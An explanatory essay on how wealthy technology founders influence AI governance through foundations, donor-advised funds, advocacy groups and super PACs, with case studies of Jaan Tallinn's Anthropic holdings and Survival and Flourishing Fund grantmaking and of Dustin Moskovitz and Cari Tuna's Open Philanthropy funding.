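# How wealthy technology founders and donors influence AI governance, and how independent their advocacy is

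## How a founder's fortune becomes influence over AI policy

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company commitments and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Private money pays for much of the research, advice and campaigning that reaches the officials who write the laws. A good part of that money comes from people who made fortunes in technology, some by founding and selling a company and others by investing early in one. They fund think tanks, university centres, policy staff, public campaigns and, increasingly, election spending.

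Many of these donors understood AI, and had money to spend on it, before most governments took an interest. Many also own part of the industry. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. The Center is an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on such spending. According to the Center, OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models), are each worth close to $1 trillion. At that valuation, someone who owns 1% of either company gains or loses $100 million when its share price moves by 1%, and a new law can easily move the price by more.

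Donors also have motives other than profit. Several large donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and that has directed much money to AI safety. Its members often stress existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A donor can be sincerely concerned about this risk and also own AI shares.

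### From exit to grant

The path usually starts with an exit, the point at which a founder sells a company, leaves it, or can freely sell its shares. These events can happen separately, since a founder can resign and keep every share, or sell most of them and stay in charge. A founder can also move into AI from another industry, for example by selling a payments firm and investing the proceeds in an AI start-up. The donor's AI holdings after the exit, meaning shares or fund interests whose value depends on AI companies, are therefore what matters for policy.

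Next the donor chooses a legal vehicle, which determines how the money may be used and who can find out about it. Much of this giving passes through the United States, so American tax law has an outsized effect. Chung (2025) explains the rules to Congress in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not campaign for or against candidates. If it gets its money from a few sources, it is normally a private foundation. It must then pay a 20% tax on any spending on lobbying, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the spending in time. A public charity, which has broader financial support, may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its work.

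Charities can choose a numerical limit instead of being held to that vague phrase. They may then spend on lobbying, tax-free, 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity reaches that cap at a budget of $17 million, and further donations do not raise it. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2% of eligible charities had chosen this option.

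These limits leave more room than they seem to. The law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation. Chung lists activities that may fall outside that definition, including nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature officially requests, and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. The US tax authority, the IRS, also lists nonpartisan analysis, study and research as exceptions for private foundations. So a foundation can pay for a study of whether governments should license AI models, or for technical advice to an agency that is drafting safety standards. It can also support a public charity that lobbies. According to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations*, the charity's lobbying counts against the foundation only if the foundation earmarked the grant for lobbying.

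A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor's contributions are irrevocable and the sponsor legally controls them, though the IRS notes that the donor keeps the privilege of advising on grants and investments. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* explains that the sponsor must give each donor a statement that the sponsor alone owns and controls the assets.

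Founders can fund overtly political work through two other kinds of organization. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby without limit on matters related to its purpose, and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity. A super PAC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not contribute to them directly.

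Last, a donor can skip tax exemption and use a limited liability company, or LLC. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did this in 2015, when they pledged 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth more than $45 billion. The legal scholar Dana Brakman Reiser points out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that an LLC can make grants, buy companies and lobby without a foundation's disclosure duties. She adds that its owners can close it and take the assets back, though she does not suggest that Chan and Zuckerberg intend to.

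| Vehicle | Tax treatment of a gift | Lobbying and campaigning | What the public learns about donors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Deductible: cash up to 30% of income, appreciated property up to 20% | 20% tax on any lobbying; no campaigning | Names of large donors | Chung; Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| Public charity | Deductible: cash up to 60% of income, appreciated property up to 30% | Limited lobbying; no campaigning | Amounts; names go only to the IRS | Chung; Stanford Social Innovation Review |
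| Donor-advised fund | Deductible at once, as a gift to a public charity | No political activity | As for a public charity | Stanford Social Innovation Review; IRS |
| 501(c)(4) group | Not deductible | Unlimited lobbying; campaigning as a secondary activity | Amounts, usually without names | Chung |
| Super PAC | Not deductible | Unlimited independent campaign spending | Names, though the original source may stay hidden | Congressional Research Service |
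| LLC | No deduction until the LLC gives to a charity | No tax-law limit; lobbying and election laws still apply | No tax filing that names donors | Stanford Social Innovation Review |

The tax rules make research cheaper to fund than lobbying. Since 2026, a top-rate taxpayer has saved at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, and only on giving above 0.5% of income, according to the Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*. Within those limits, a dollar for a charity's policy research costs the donor as little as 65 cents, while a dollar for an advocacy group costs the full dollar. Founders can still avoid capital gains tax by giving an advocacy group their shares, which often cost them next to nothing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities* shows that a donor owes no capital gains tax on appreciated stock given to a charity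 or a 501(c)(4), but does owe it on stock given to a political committee.

Large donors rarely use only one vehicle. Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?* reports that Arnold Ventures, the giving operation of Laura and John Arnold, comprises a foundation, a donor-advised fund and a separate body called the Action Now Initiative. Money can also move between vehicles. If a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the public filing may name only the 501(c)(4). Foundation grants can be traced through public records, but the money behind many advocacy groups cannot, so ranking donors by their visible grants tends to overrate those who fund research and underrate those who fund lobbying.

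### From grant to policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence US rules. Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials see as the problem and which answers they consider sensible, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and industry influence on academic research in 10. The study concerns companies, but a private donor can use nearly all the same channels.

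One way to gain influence is to pay for government staff. An academic interviewee said that some government roles have no public funding or need a third party to pay for them. Such offices lack technical knowledge, and providing it can affect their policy choices. A former congressional staffer said that more technical knowledge sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Research funding works more slowly, by affecting which questions scholars have the time and computing power to study. Election money can influence officials before anyone spends it. According to one interviewee, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would back "like-minded candidates", many elected officials understood the firm to oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI.

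### Independence and capture

Independence here means the ability to reach and publish a conclusion that harms the funder's interests without losing money or position. Someone who agrees with a funder can still be independent in this sense. Publishing one critical article does not prove independence if the article didn't address anything the funder cared about.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must be met, so a law that industry sought is not capture if it serves the public interest. Harm to the public interest is harder to establish than industry influence, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. The people they interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. When interviewed in early 2024, most of them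 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured.

In public debate, "regulatory capture" usually has the meaning it has in the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out rivals. Most of the interviewees instead feared weak rules, or none. The accusation of capture can therefore be made against both a donor who wants AI companies to need a licence and an investor who wants them left alone. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the companies making the accusation are sincere.

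Donors can shape a debate without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree with them. The former staffer described this selection effect as backing "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up" with the funder's own. A funding effect occurs when recipients change what they say or study because of the money. The two look alike from outside because the funded groups sound like the funder in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the recipients said before they were funded, or what comparable groups said without the funding. Even if selection is the only effect and recipients say what they believe, a rich donor still decides which sincere advocates can afford an office in Washington.

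### How money binds

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not that influence occurs. Outsiders can therefore identify a conflict without having to guess a donor's motives. The chapter includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends and family among the interests that can distort judgment. It explains that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it necessarily corrupts more.

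A donor's most obvious interest in AI policy is their investments in AI companies. Business plans can limit a donor's independence as much, since someone who owns no AI shares today may plan to start an AI company next year, or may already run a firm that depends on buying AI cheaply. Donors can also have a reputation to protect, because someone who has spent a decade warning about AI, or promoting it, loses standing if the opposite view turns out to be right.

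Family ties and friendships are harder to quantify. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distributes much of the multibillion-dollar giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the funder held no equity in OpenAI. It also discloses that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both technical advisers to the funder, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky married Daniela. Even a complete disclosure in 2017 could not have covered the shareholding that this relationship later brought.

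The last tie is the recipient's dependence on the funder. Open Philanthropy concedes on the same page that a group that gets a high proportion of its money from one source may become "dependent on us and accountable primarily to us". It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, but less comfortable with its share at other groups working on AI risk.

In medicine, the American Academy of Family Physicians expected drug companies to provide 42% of its 2006–07 budget, according to the National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*. Keeping its services without industry money would have meant raising members' dues by about $600, to about $1,000 a year. The Society of General Internal Medicine capped any single health-care company's contribution at 5% of its operating budget, which members' dues make possible. A young AI policy group with no paying members and two or three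 interested foundations would far exceed that cap.

According to the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy requires staff who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests. Its lawyers can then call for disclosure to the other approvers, an independent reviewer, or full recusal. Staff also may not trade in companies on a restricted list. Such rules cover the people who choose grants, but a conflict created by the donor's own fortune needs a different remedy, usually selling the assets or giving them away irrevocably.

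### Personal and institutional interest

Suppose a donor holds $10 billion of shares in an AI company. If the price rises by 10%, she is $1 billion richer, so she has a personal interest in any policy that would cause such a rise. If she irrevocably gives all the shares to a private foundation, the same rise brings her nothing, but the foundation has another $1 billion to spend on its work. Because a foundation must pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, its minimum annual spending also rises by about $50 million.

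The donor no longer has a personal financial interest, but an institutional interest remains, because the foundation or its recipients can gain or lose from a policy even when no individual profits. A safety law that cut the share price by 10% would not make the donor poorer, but it would reduce the foundation's assets by $1 billion, leaving less for its staff and grantees. If the foundation exists to make AI safer, its budget grows when the companies it hopes to restrain succeed.

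US law would not force the foundation to sell its shares. Foundations generally have five years, or ten with an extension, to dispose of holdings above 20% of a company's voting stock before they face a 200% tax, as Brakman Reiser explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A $10 billion holding in a company worth $1 trillion is a 1% stake, below that limit. The foundation could still end most of its institutional interest by selling the shares and spreading the money across other industries.

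Whether the donor keeps a personal interest in the shares depends on how she gives them away. If she had moved them into her own LLC, she could take them back and would keep that interest. A donor-advised fund would end her interest much as the foundation does, although she could still advise the sponsor to keep the shares. A public pledge to give them away changes nothing until she carries it out. Even after a gift, she may keep influence through a seat on the board, and she will still want to have been right.

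### Does exit set a founder free?

One view is that founders who have sold their companies are freer to speak because, unlike most other AI experts, they have no employer to offend and don't need a salary. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 worked for industry. An executive at an advocacy group told them that few credible leaders on AI policy were both unaffiliated with industry and unlikely to seek a job there after government. Rich outsiders can afford to be those leaders or to pay for them, and Wei and colleagues recommend independent streams of funding. Some donors also engage in advocacy against interest, meaning that they support policies that would lower the value of their own holdings. Because they stand to lose money, this support is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of good intentions.

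The opposite view is that exit only changes the form of the founder's interest. The proceeds often go back into AI, the donor's friends run the companies, and the donor chooses grants with the same habits of mind that made the fortune. Even advocacy that seems to go against a donor's financial interest may serve it. The former congressional staffer observed that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the cost of catching up. A shareholder in such a company could profit from the regulation they call for.

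The second view is right about the need to look past the job title, but it proves too much if it treats every rich donor as equally bound. Someone who has sold all AI shares and someone who has reinvested in them stand in different positions, and records can often tell them apart. Four questions therefore apply to each case:

1. What did the money pay for? A salary in a legislator's office and a philosophy fellowship call for different kinds of evidence.
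2. What changed? A grant shows an attempt at influence. A changed bill, appointment or research agenda shows more, provided that the change would not have come anyway.
3. What did the donor stand to gain or lose, personally and through any institution that holds the donor's money?
4. Which safeguard applied, and could it have stopped the donor from getting a result that the donor wanted?

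## Jaan Tallinn's investments in the companies he warns about

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made a fortune from the internet-calling service Skype and invested part of it in AI companies that he considered dangerous. He hoped to make them safer from the inside. He also gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it to groups that study AI risks or campaign for limits on AI. In December 2026 he called for a halt to the training of new models. By then his shares in Anthropic were probably worth billions of dollars.

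### From Skype to Anthropic

Tallinn came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In April 2026, Tallinn told the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he wrote his own software to make the essays easier to read. He then decided that he could not read as fast as Yudkowsky could write, and emailed him. They met at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009 and talked for four hours, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn had been a sceptic until then. He explained in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* that he was persuaded by the argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI could design a better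 successor, which could do the same, until people lost control of the process.

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says instead that Tallinn's fears began with his investment in the London company DeepMind. That can't be right, because DeepMind did not exist until 2010. The correct order matters because it means Tallinn was already worried when he bought his first AI shares.

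Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. Kahn also lists him among the early backers of OpenAI, but Semafor reported in more detail that he offered to pay for safety research there, met regularly with Dario Amodei and others, and ultimately put in no money. When Amodei left to start Anthropic, Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round.

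Tallinn also supported the cause with his reputation. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price. In the 2018 conversation, he recalled an article in which Price admitted that he had heard the arguments about existential risk many times but began to take them seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed Tallinn to his advisory body on AI, so Tallinn was advising governments on an industry in which he had investments.

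### The case for investing in order to influence

"I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn told Semafor. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The company will find money whether or not he invests.
2. An investor who cares about safety gains a voice in the company that an indifferent investor would have used differently or not at all.
3. That voice changes what the company does.

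If all three hold, staying out would keep his hands clean and make nobody safer.

An established company can plausibly raise money without any particular investor. Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by April 2023. In November 2026 Anthropic held an $81 billion stock market listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*), about 650 times the size of the round Tallinn led. The company is also due to join the Nasdaq-100 share index, and funds that track an index are designed to buy whatever is in it, regardless of what their managers think of the company.

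Anthropic had no product to sell in 2021, and accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn reached out as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Forbes article, says Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn among others. If Amodei was already talking to several people, someone else might have led the round. But a lead investor usually also gives others the confidence to invest. And since Moskovitz also worried about AI risk, some of the money that Tallinn displaced may have belonged to investors who shared that concern.

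Tallinn told Semafor that he had doubts at the time. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but worried that "this is proliferation" and that one more competitor could speed everyone up. That worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was simply displacing other investors. If his investment added to the race, Anthropic would have had less money without him, or got it later.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had planned to build a comfortable lead in AI and then stop, using the lead as time to make the technology safe. Tallinn told Hsu that this plan failed once OpenAI, and then Anthropic, xAI and others, came close behind. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic did not ruin the plan, because OpenAI had started the race years before Anthropic existed. But after backing DeepMind, whose safety plan depended on a lead, he helped to finance a company that narrowed it.

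Shareholders normally influence a company through its board, but Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's. In 2023 he said that he had wanted someone he trusted there and had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he gave another reason, saying that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that he co-founded. Both reasons can be true. By not taking a seat, he gave up his best channel of influence inside Anthropic to stay independent enough to campaign for rules against it. The argument for investing to gain influence leaves out this trade-off.

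Only cases where Tallinn and the company wanted different things can show whether his voice as an investor changes its decisions. Tallinn credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it addressed safety concerns. But Singh, in *Anthropic*, attributes the delay to the founders' own fear of starting a race, and people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected safety. The founders would probably have waited without him. The selection effect seen with donors also applies to Tallinn as an investor, because he picked people who already agreed with him.

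Tallinn and Anthropic wanted different things in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs Tallinn had funded signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy was not to sign petitions, and the company added in a statement that debate about different approaches to AI safety was helpful. The policy explains why Anthropic did not sign, but a company can slow down without signing anything, and no leading developer paused.

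### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn was disappointed. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor that April. He said AI companies were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the worry. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. He now believed the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power a developer may use to train a new model.

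Tallinn told Hsu that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race while the race continues. A legal cap addresses this problem because it binds every company under the same government at once, so none has to slow down first. It also doesn't need an insider to argue for it, so it suits someone who no longer believes in investor influence.

By 2026 Tallinn no longer believed he had much influence over Anthropic. When Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade the company to delay the release of Mythos, a very capable model, he said he had not done so directly. He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic and its board grew, and that events moved too fast for someone who did not live nearby to follow. He did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do.

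One could still defend the original investment on the narrower ground that an investor who never pushes for faster growth does some good by taking the place of one who would. That may have mattered in a $124 million round, but Amazon and Google are now shareholders too. A more serious problem is that an investor has the most influence when a company is small and short of money, which is also when his money is most likely to create something that would not otherwise exist. By the time the company could clearly do without him, it no longer has to listen to him, so the three premises are never all strong at once.

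Tallinn got a more definite result by donating for a stated purpose to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He held just under 9% of the company. According to Kahn, he gave it ether worth about $434,000 in 2018 and bitcoin worth about $316,000 in 2020, to pay for work on making AI systems fair, private and explainable. Faculty's chief executive said the money helped to hire several safety experts. Tallinn did not need a say in the company to get that result, but as a shareholder he stood to gain if the gifts raised its value.

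### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the money

Tallinn's giving is larger and better documented than his influence as a shareholder. In 2020, when he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, he made a five-year giving pledge tied to the price of one cryptocurrency, ether. For 2024 the pledge came to $42 million, which is 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price of $2,100. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he exceeded it, with $51 million in grants.

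Much of this money passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applicants and recommends grants to its funders. Tallinn helped to develop its method, the "S-Process", in which the S stands for simulation. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and the announcements of individual rounds describe how it works:

1. Applicants first seek a Speculation Grant, a quick advance that guarantees them a place in the round. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses, approve these advances. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
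2. The funders agree on a panel of four to twelve recommenders. Each recommender states the marginal value of money to each applicant, meaning how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount. Recommenders discuss these figures and revise them.
3. The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, by stating how valuable it would be to let each one direct the first dollars, the next dollars and so on.
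4. Software combines the two sets of figures into a recommended amount for each applicant.
5. The funder can adjust the amounts, and decides whether to pay them.

In a simplified example of the method, with invented numbers, a funder has $300,000 to give in blocks of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, score what a first and a second block would achieve at each of three applicants.

| Applicant | Ana's scores (first block, second block) | Ben's scores (first block, second block) |
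|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| University lab | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Campaign group | 0, 0 | 9, 4 |

Suppose the funder trusts Ana more and lets her direct two blocks and Ben one. Ana gives both of hers to the think tank, because she rates its second block (7) above the lab's first (6). Ben gives his to the campaign group. The lab gets nothing, although it is the only applicant they both like. If the funder had averaged the scores instead, the lab would have come first with 6, ahead of the think tank with 5 and the campaign group with 4.5, and each would have received $100,000.

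Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system is designed to generally favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable. Unusual projects can therefore get money that a committee vote would deny them. SFF has also added a simulated recommender that uses the panel's average scores, and it accounted for about a tenth of the total in 2025.

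The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the totals up to 2024, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the figure for 2025.

| Year | Rounds | Total paid or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3 million, including $9.6 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised |
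| 2024 | 2 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Other funders contributed to some earlier rounds, but Tallinn was the only funder of the main rounds in 2024 and 2025.

### Does the method limit the donor's control?

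It limits his control over individual grants. Tallinn doesn't have to form a view of each applicant, and a recommender can direct money to a group Tallinn would not have found or chosen. But in the invented example, if the funder trusts Ben more and gives him two blocks, Ben spends one on the campaign group and the other on the lab, while Ana's single block goes to the think tank. This moves $100,000 from the think tank to the lab without the funder expressing an opinion about either.

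The 2025 round shows how far SFF's final allocations can differ from its estimates. Beside its main panel, SFF ran a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave behind and a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated power, and it estimated a budget of $2 million to $4 million for each. The Freedom recommenders directed $14.0 million (41% of the total) and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million (5%). SFF does not break down how much of that gap came from the recommenders' own scores and how much from Tallinn's ratings and adjustments.

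SFF's rules also let Tallinn and other funders make grants that the process did not endorse. The two SFF rounds of 2024 add up to less than half of the $51 million Tallinn reported giving that year, although the $51 million may include payments from earlier rounds. He also set the philanthropic priorities that guide applicants and Speculators for 2026.

Some features work as safeguards. Recommenders may publicly disown a grant, and SFF marks such grants in its results. They may also publish their own scores, which would help outsiders see where the final amounts departed from the panel's advice. However, the circle of people is small, and those who judge applicants overlap with those who apply. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were two of the six main-track recommenders in 2025, when MIRI was recommended $1.6 million. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom recommenders,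 so the main-track panel had little influence on the total.

Recipients' independence depends more on having other sources of money than on how one donor makes his decisions. SFF took a modest step towards this in 2025, when it began offering matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended, and the algorithm favoured applicants who accepted them. Tallinn called this an experiment to make applicants raise funds more widely, because SFF money had become "ridiculously contested".

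Tallinn's grants are some evidence that he does not use his money to protect his shares. The 2025 list includes $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks what the leading companies do about safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers in AI. MIRI campaigns for an international treaty to stop the AI race and wants to end the business that makes his Anthropic shares valuable. The largest recommendation, $2.0 million, went to the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes how such a race could end in disaster.

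Tallinn told Hsu that one can be fairly sure the money has an impact but much less sure whether that impact is good or bad, because much technical safety research has also helped companies build more capable systems. His efforts to shape legislation had made little progress with the current US administration, and he was turning towards building public demand for rules.

### Calling for a halt while holding the shares

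On 5 December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people failed to keep AI under control. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) and *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026) both report that he wanted a moratorium on training new models, while existing ones stayed in use.

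Outsiders don't know exactly how much money this could cost him. In April, Hsu suggested to him that his Anthropic stake was worth $10 billion, but warned that the figure came from a chatbot and could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, writes that the stake is "reportedly" worth about $18 billion, which would be 1.2% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation Singh gives for the stock market listing. If either estimate of the stake is even roughly right, Anthropic shares now make up most of his fortune, which one publication put at $900 million in 2019.

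Tallinn's advocacy appears to run against his financial interest, because a ban on training new models would remove much of the growth that investors in Anthropic have paid for. The usual reply is that if governments ignore him, he keeps his shares and they may go on rising. That is true and makes his position comfortable, but it doesn't explain why he campaigns, because an investor who only wanted the profit could keep quiet.

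A better objection is that Tallinn's public warnings cost him little. Suppose that he does hold $18 billion in shares and that a moratorium would halve their price, costing him $9 billion. If a BBC interview raises the chance of a moratorium by one in ten thousand, its expected cost to him is $900,000. The $51 million he gave away in 2024 was a certain cost, so his grants are much stronger evidence of sincerity than his interviews.

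Others suspect that the policy would help the company. Dina notes that the BBC reported that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, while other critics treat dire predictions as product hype. The first criticism partly applies to Tallinn's proposal. If training stopped while current models stayed on sale, Anthropic would keep its customers, remain one of the leading developers, and save the cost of training. I would still expect the shares to fall, since investors who value the company at $1.5 trillion are presumably counting on much better models.

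In the same interview, Tallinn also said the Trump administration took a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Neither suspicion explains this remark, since the decision restricted a company he had invested in and did not affect its rivals' products.

If Tallinn's future grants come from gains on Anthropic stock, the organizations he funds also have a financial interest in its price. The matching pledges reduce that interest only to the extent that other donors hold different assets.

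Tallinn could remove most of the conflict by selling his shares. Early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing, but then a holder of about 1% of a company this large can sell without anyone's help. In 2021 he also had a non-financial reason to hold the shares, because they were meant to give him a say in the company, but by his own account he now has very little.

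## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's funding of AI safety

Dustin Moskovitz helped his Harvard roommate Mark Zuckerberg start Facebook in 2004 and left in 2008 to found Asana, a project-management software company. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, now fund AI safety work. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), which reposts the opening of a *New York Times* article, describes Moskovitz as the biggest funder of non-profits devoted to the subject. The couple bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, as Tallinn did, but unlike him they gave their stake to a non-profit, almost two years before the company's stock market listing.

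### From Facebook shares to grants

The couple's money reaches recipients through two organizations. Good Ventures, the private foundation they set up in 2011, has no staff. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, employs the people who choose causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. It grew out of a joint project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Tuna chairs Coefficient, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with her. She therefore helps run the organization that advises her and Moskovitz, who are together its biggest client.

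Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion so far, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. The couple therefore supplied roughly 80% of the 2025 total.

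Public filings probably show only part of the couple's giving. Berger's growth figures imply that they gave roughly $550 million through his organization in 2024. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which summarizes the foundation's tax returns, lists total expenses of $377 million for that year. Timing may explain some of the gap, since a foundation can pay out one grant over several years. The couple may also give through other vehicles.

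AI safety is a small part of what Moskovitz and Tuna fund. In 2024 Good Ventures provided $203.4 million for international development, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*, while Coefficient directed $46 million to technical AI safety research. That research funding rose to $157 million in 2025, about 15% of Coefficient's budget, spread over more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure excludes Coefficient's work on AI policy, but is still four and a half times the $34.9 million given to all causes that year by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main programme of Tallinn, another leading donor in the field.

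The increase followed a public call for proposals, in which Coefficient's staff listed the research directions they wanted to fund. A funder of this size can influence a field without telling scientists what to conclude, because researchers who need money tend to propose work on the list.

The staff seem to have persuaded the donors about AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz recalls dismissing the warnings as "sci-fi" when he began investing in AI in 2012. Tuna cared most about global health, and told Stanford PACS that she changed her mind by watching AI improve and by trusting the colleagues closest to it. Berger was also sceptical at first. The couple's safety grants began in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so they cannot have started them to help the company.

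### A board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was meant to buy influence. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. It would pay $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, as a board member, would oversee the safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend.

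Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's friendships and his engagement when it announced the grant. On the same page, it counts "informal relationships" between the two organizations as an advantage because they would help people communicate. It also says that it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading suitable organizations largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI, so employees of the recipient may have helped identify it as a good recipient. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, which is more than most funders do, but it does not say whether the two men stayed out of that judgment.

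The size of the grant drew criticism at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman wrote that it was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a respected safety funder. The grant announcement partly supports his argument. It lists greater legitimacy for safety work among the benefits that Open Philanthropy hoped to get from working closely with a leading laboratory, so each side could lend the other some standing.

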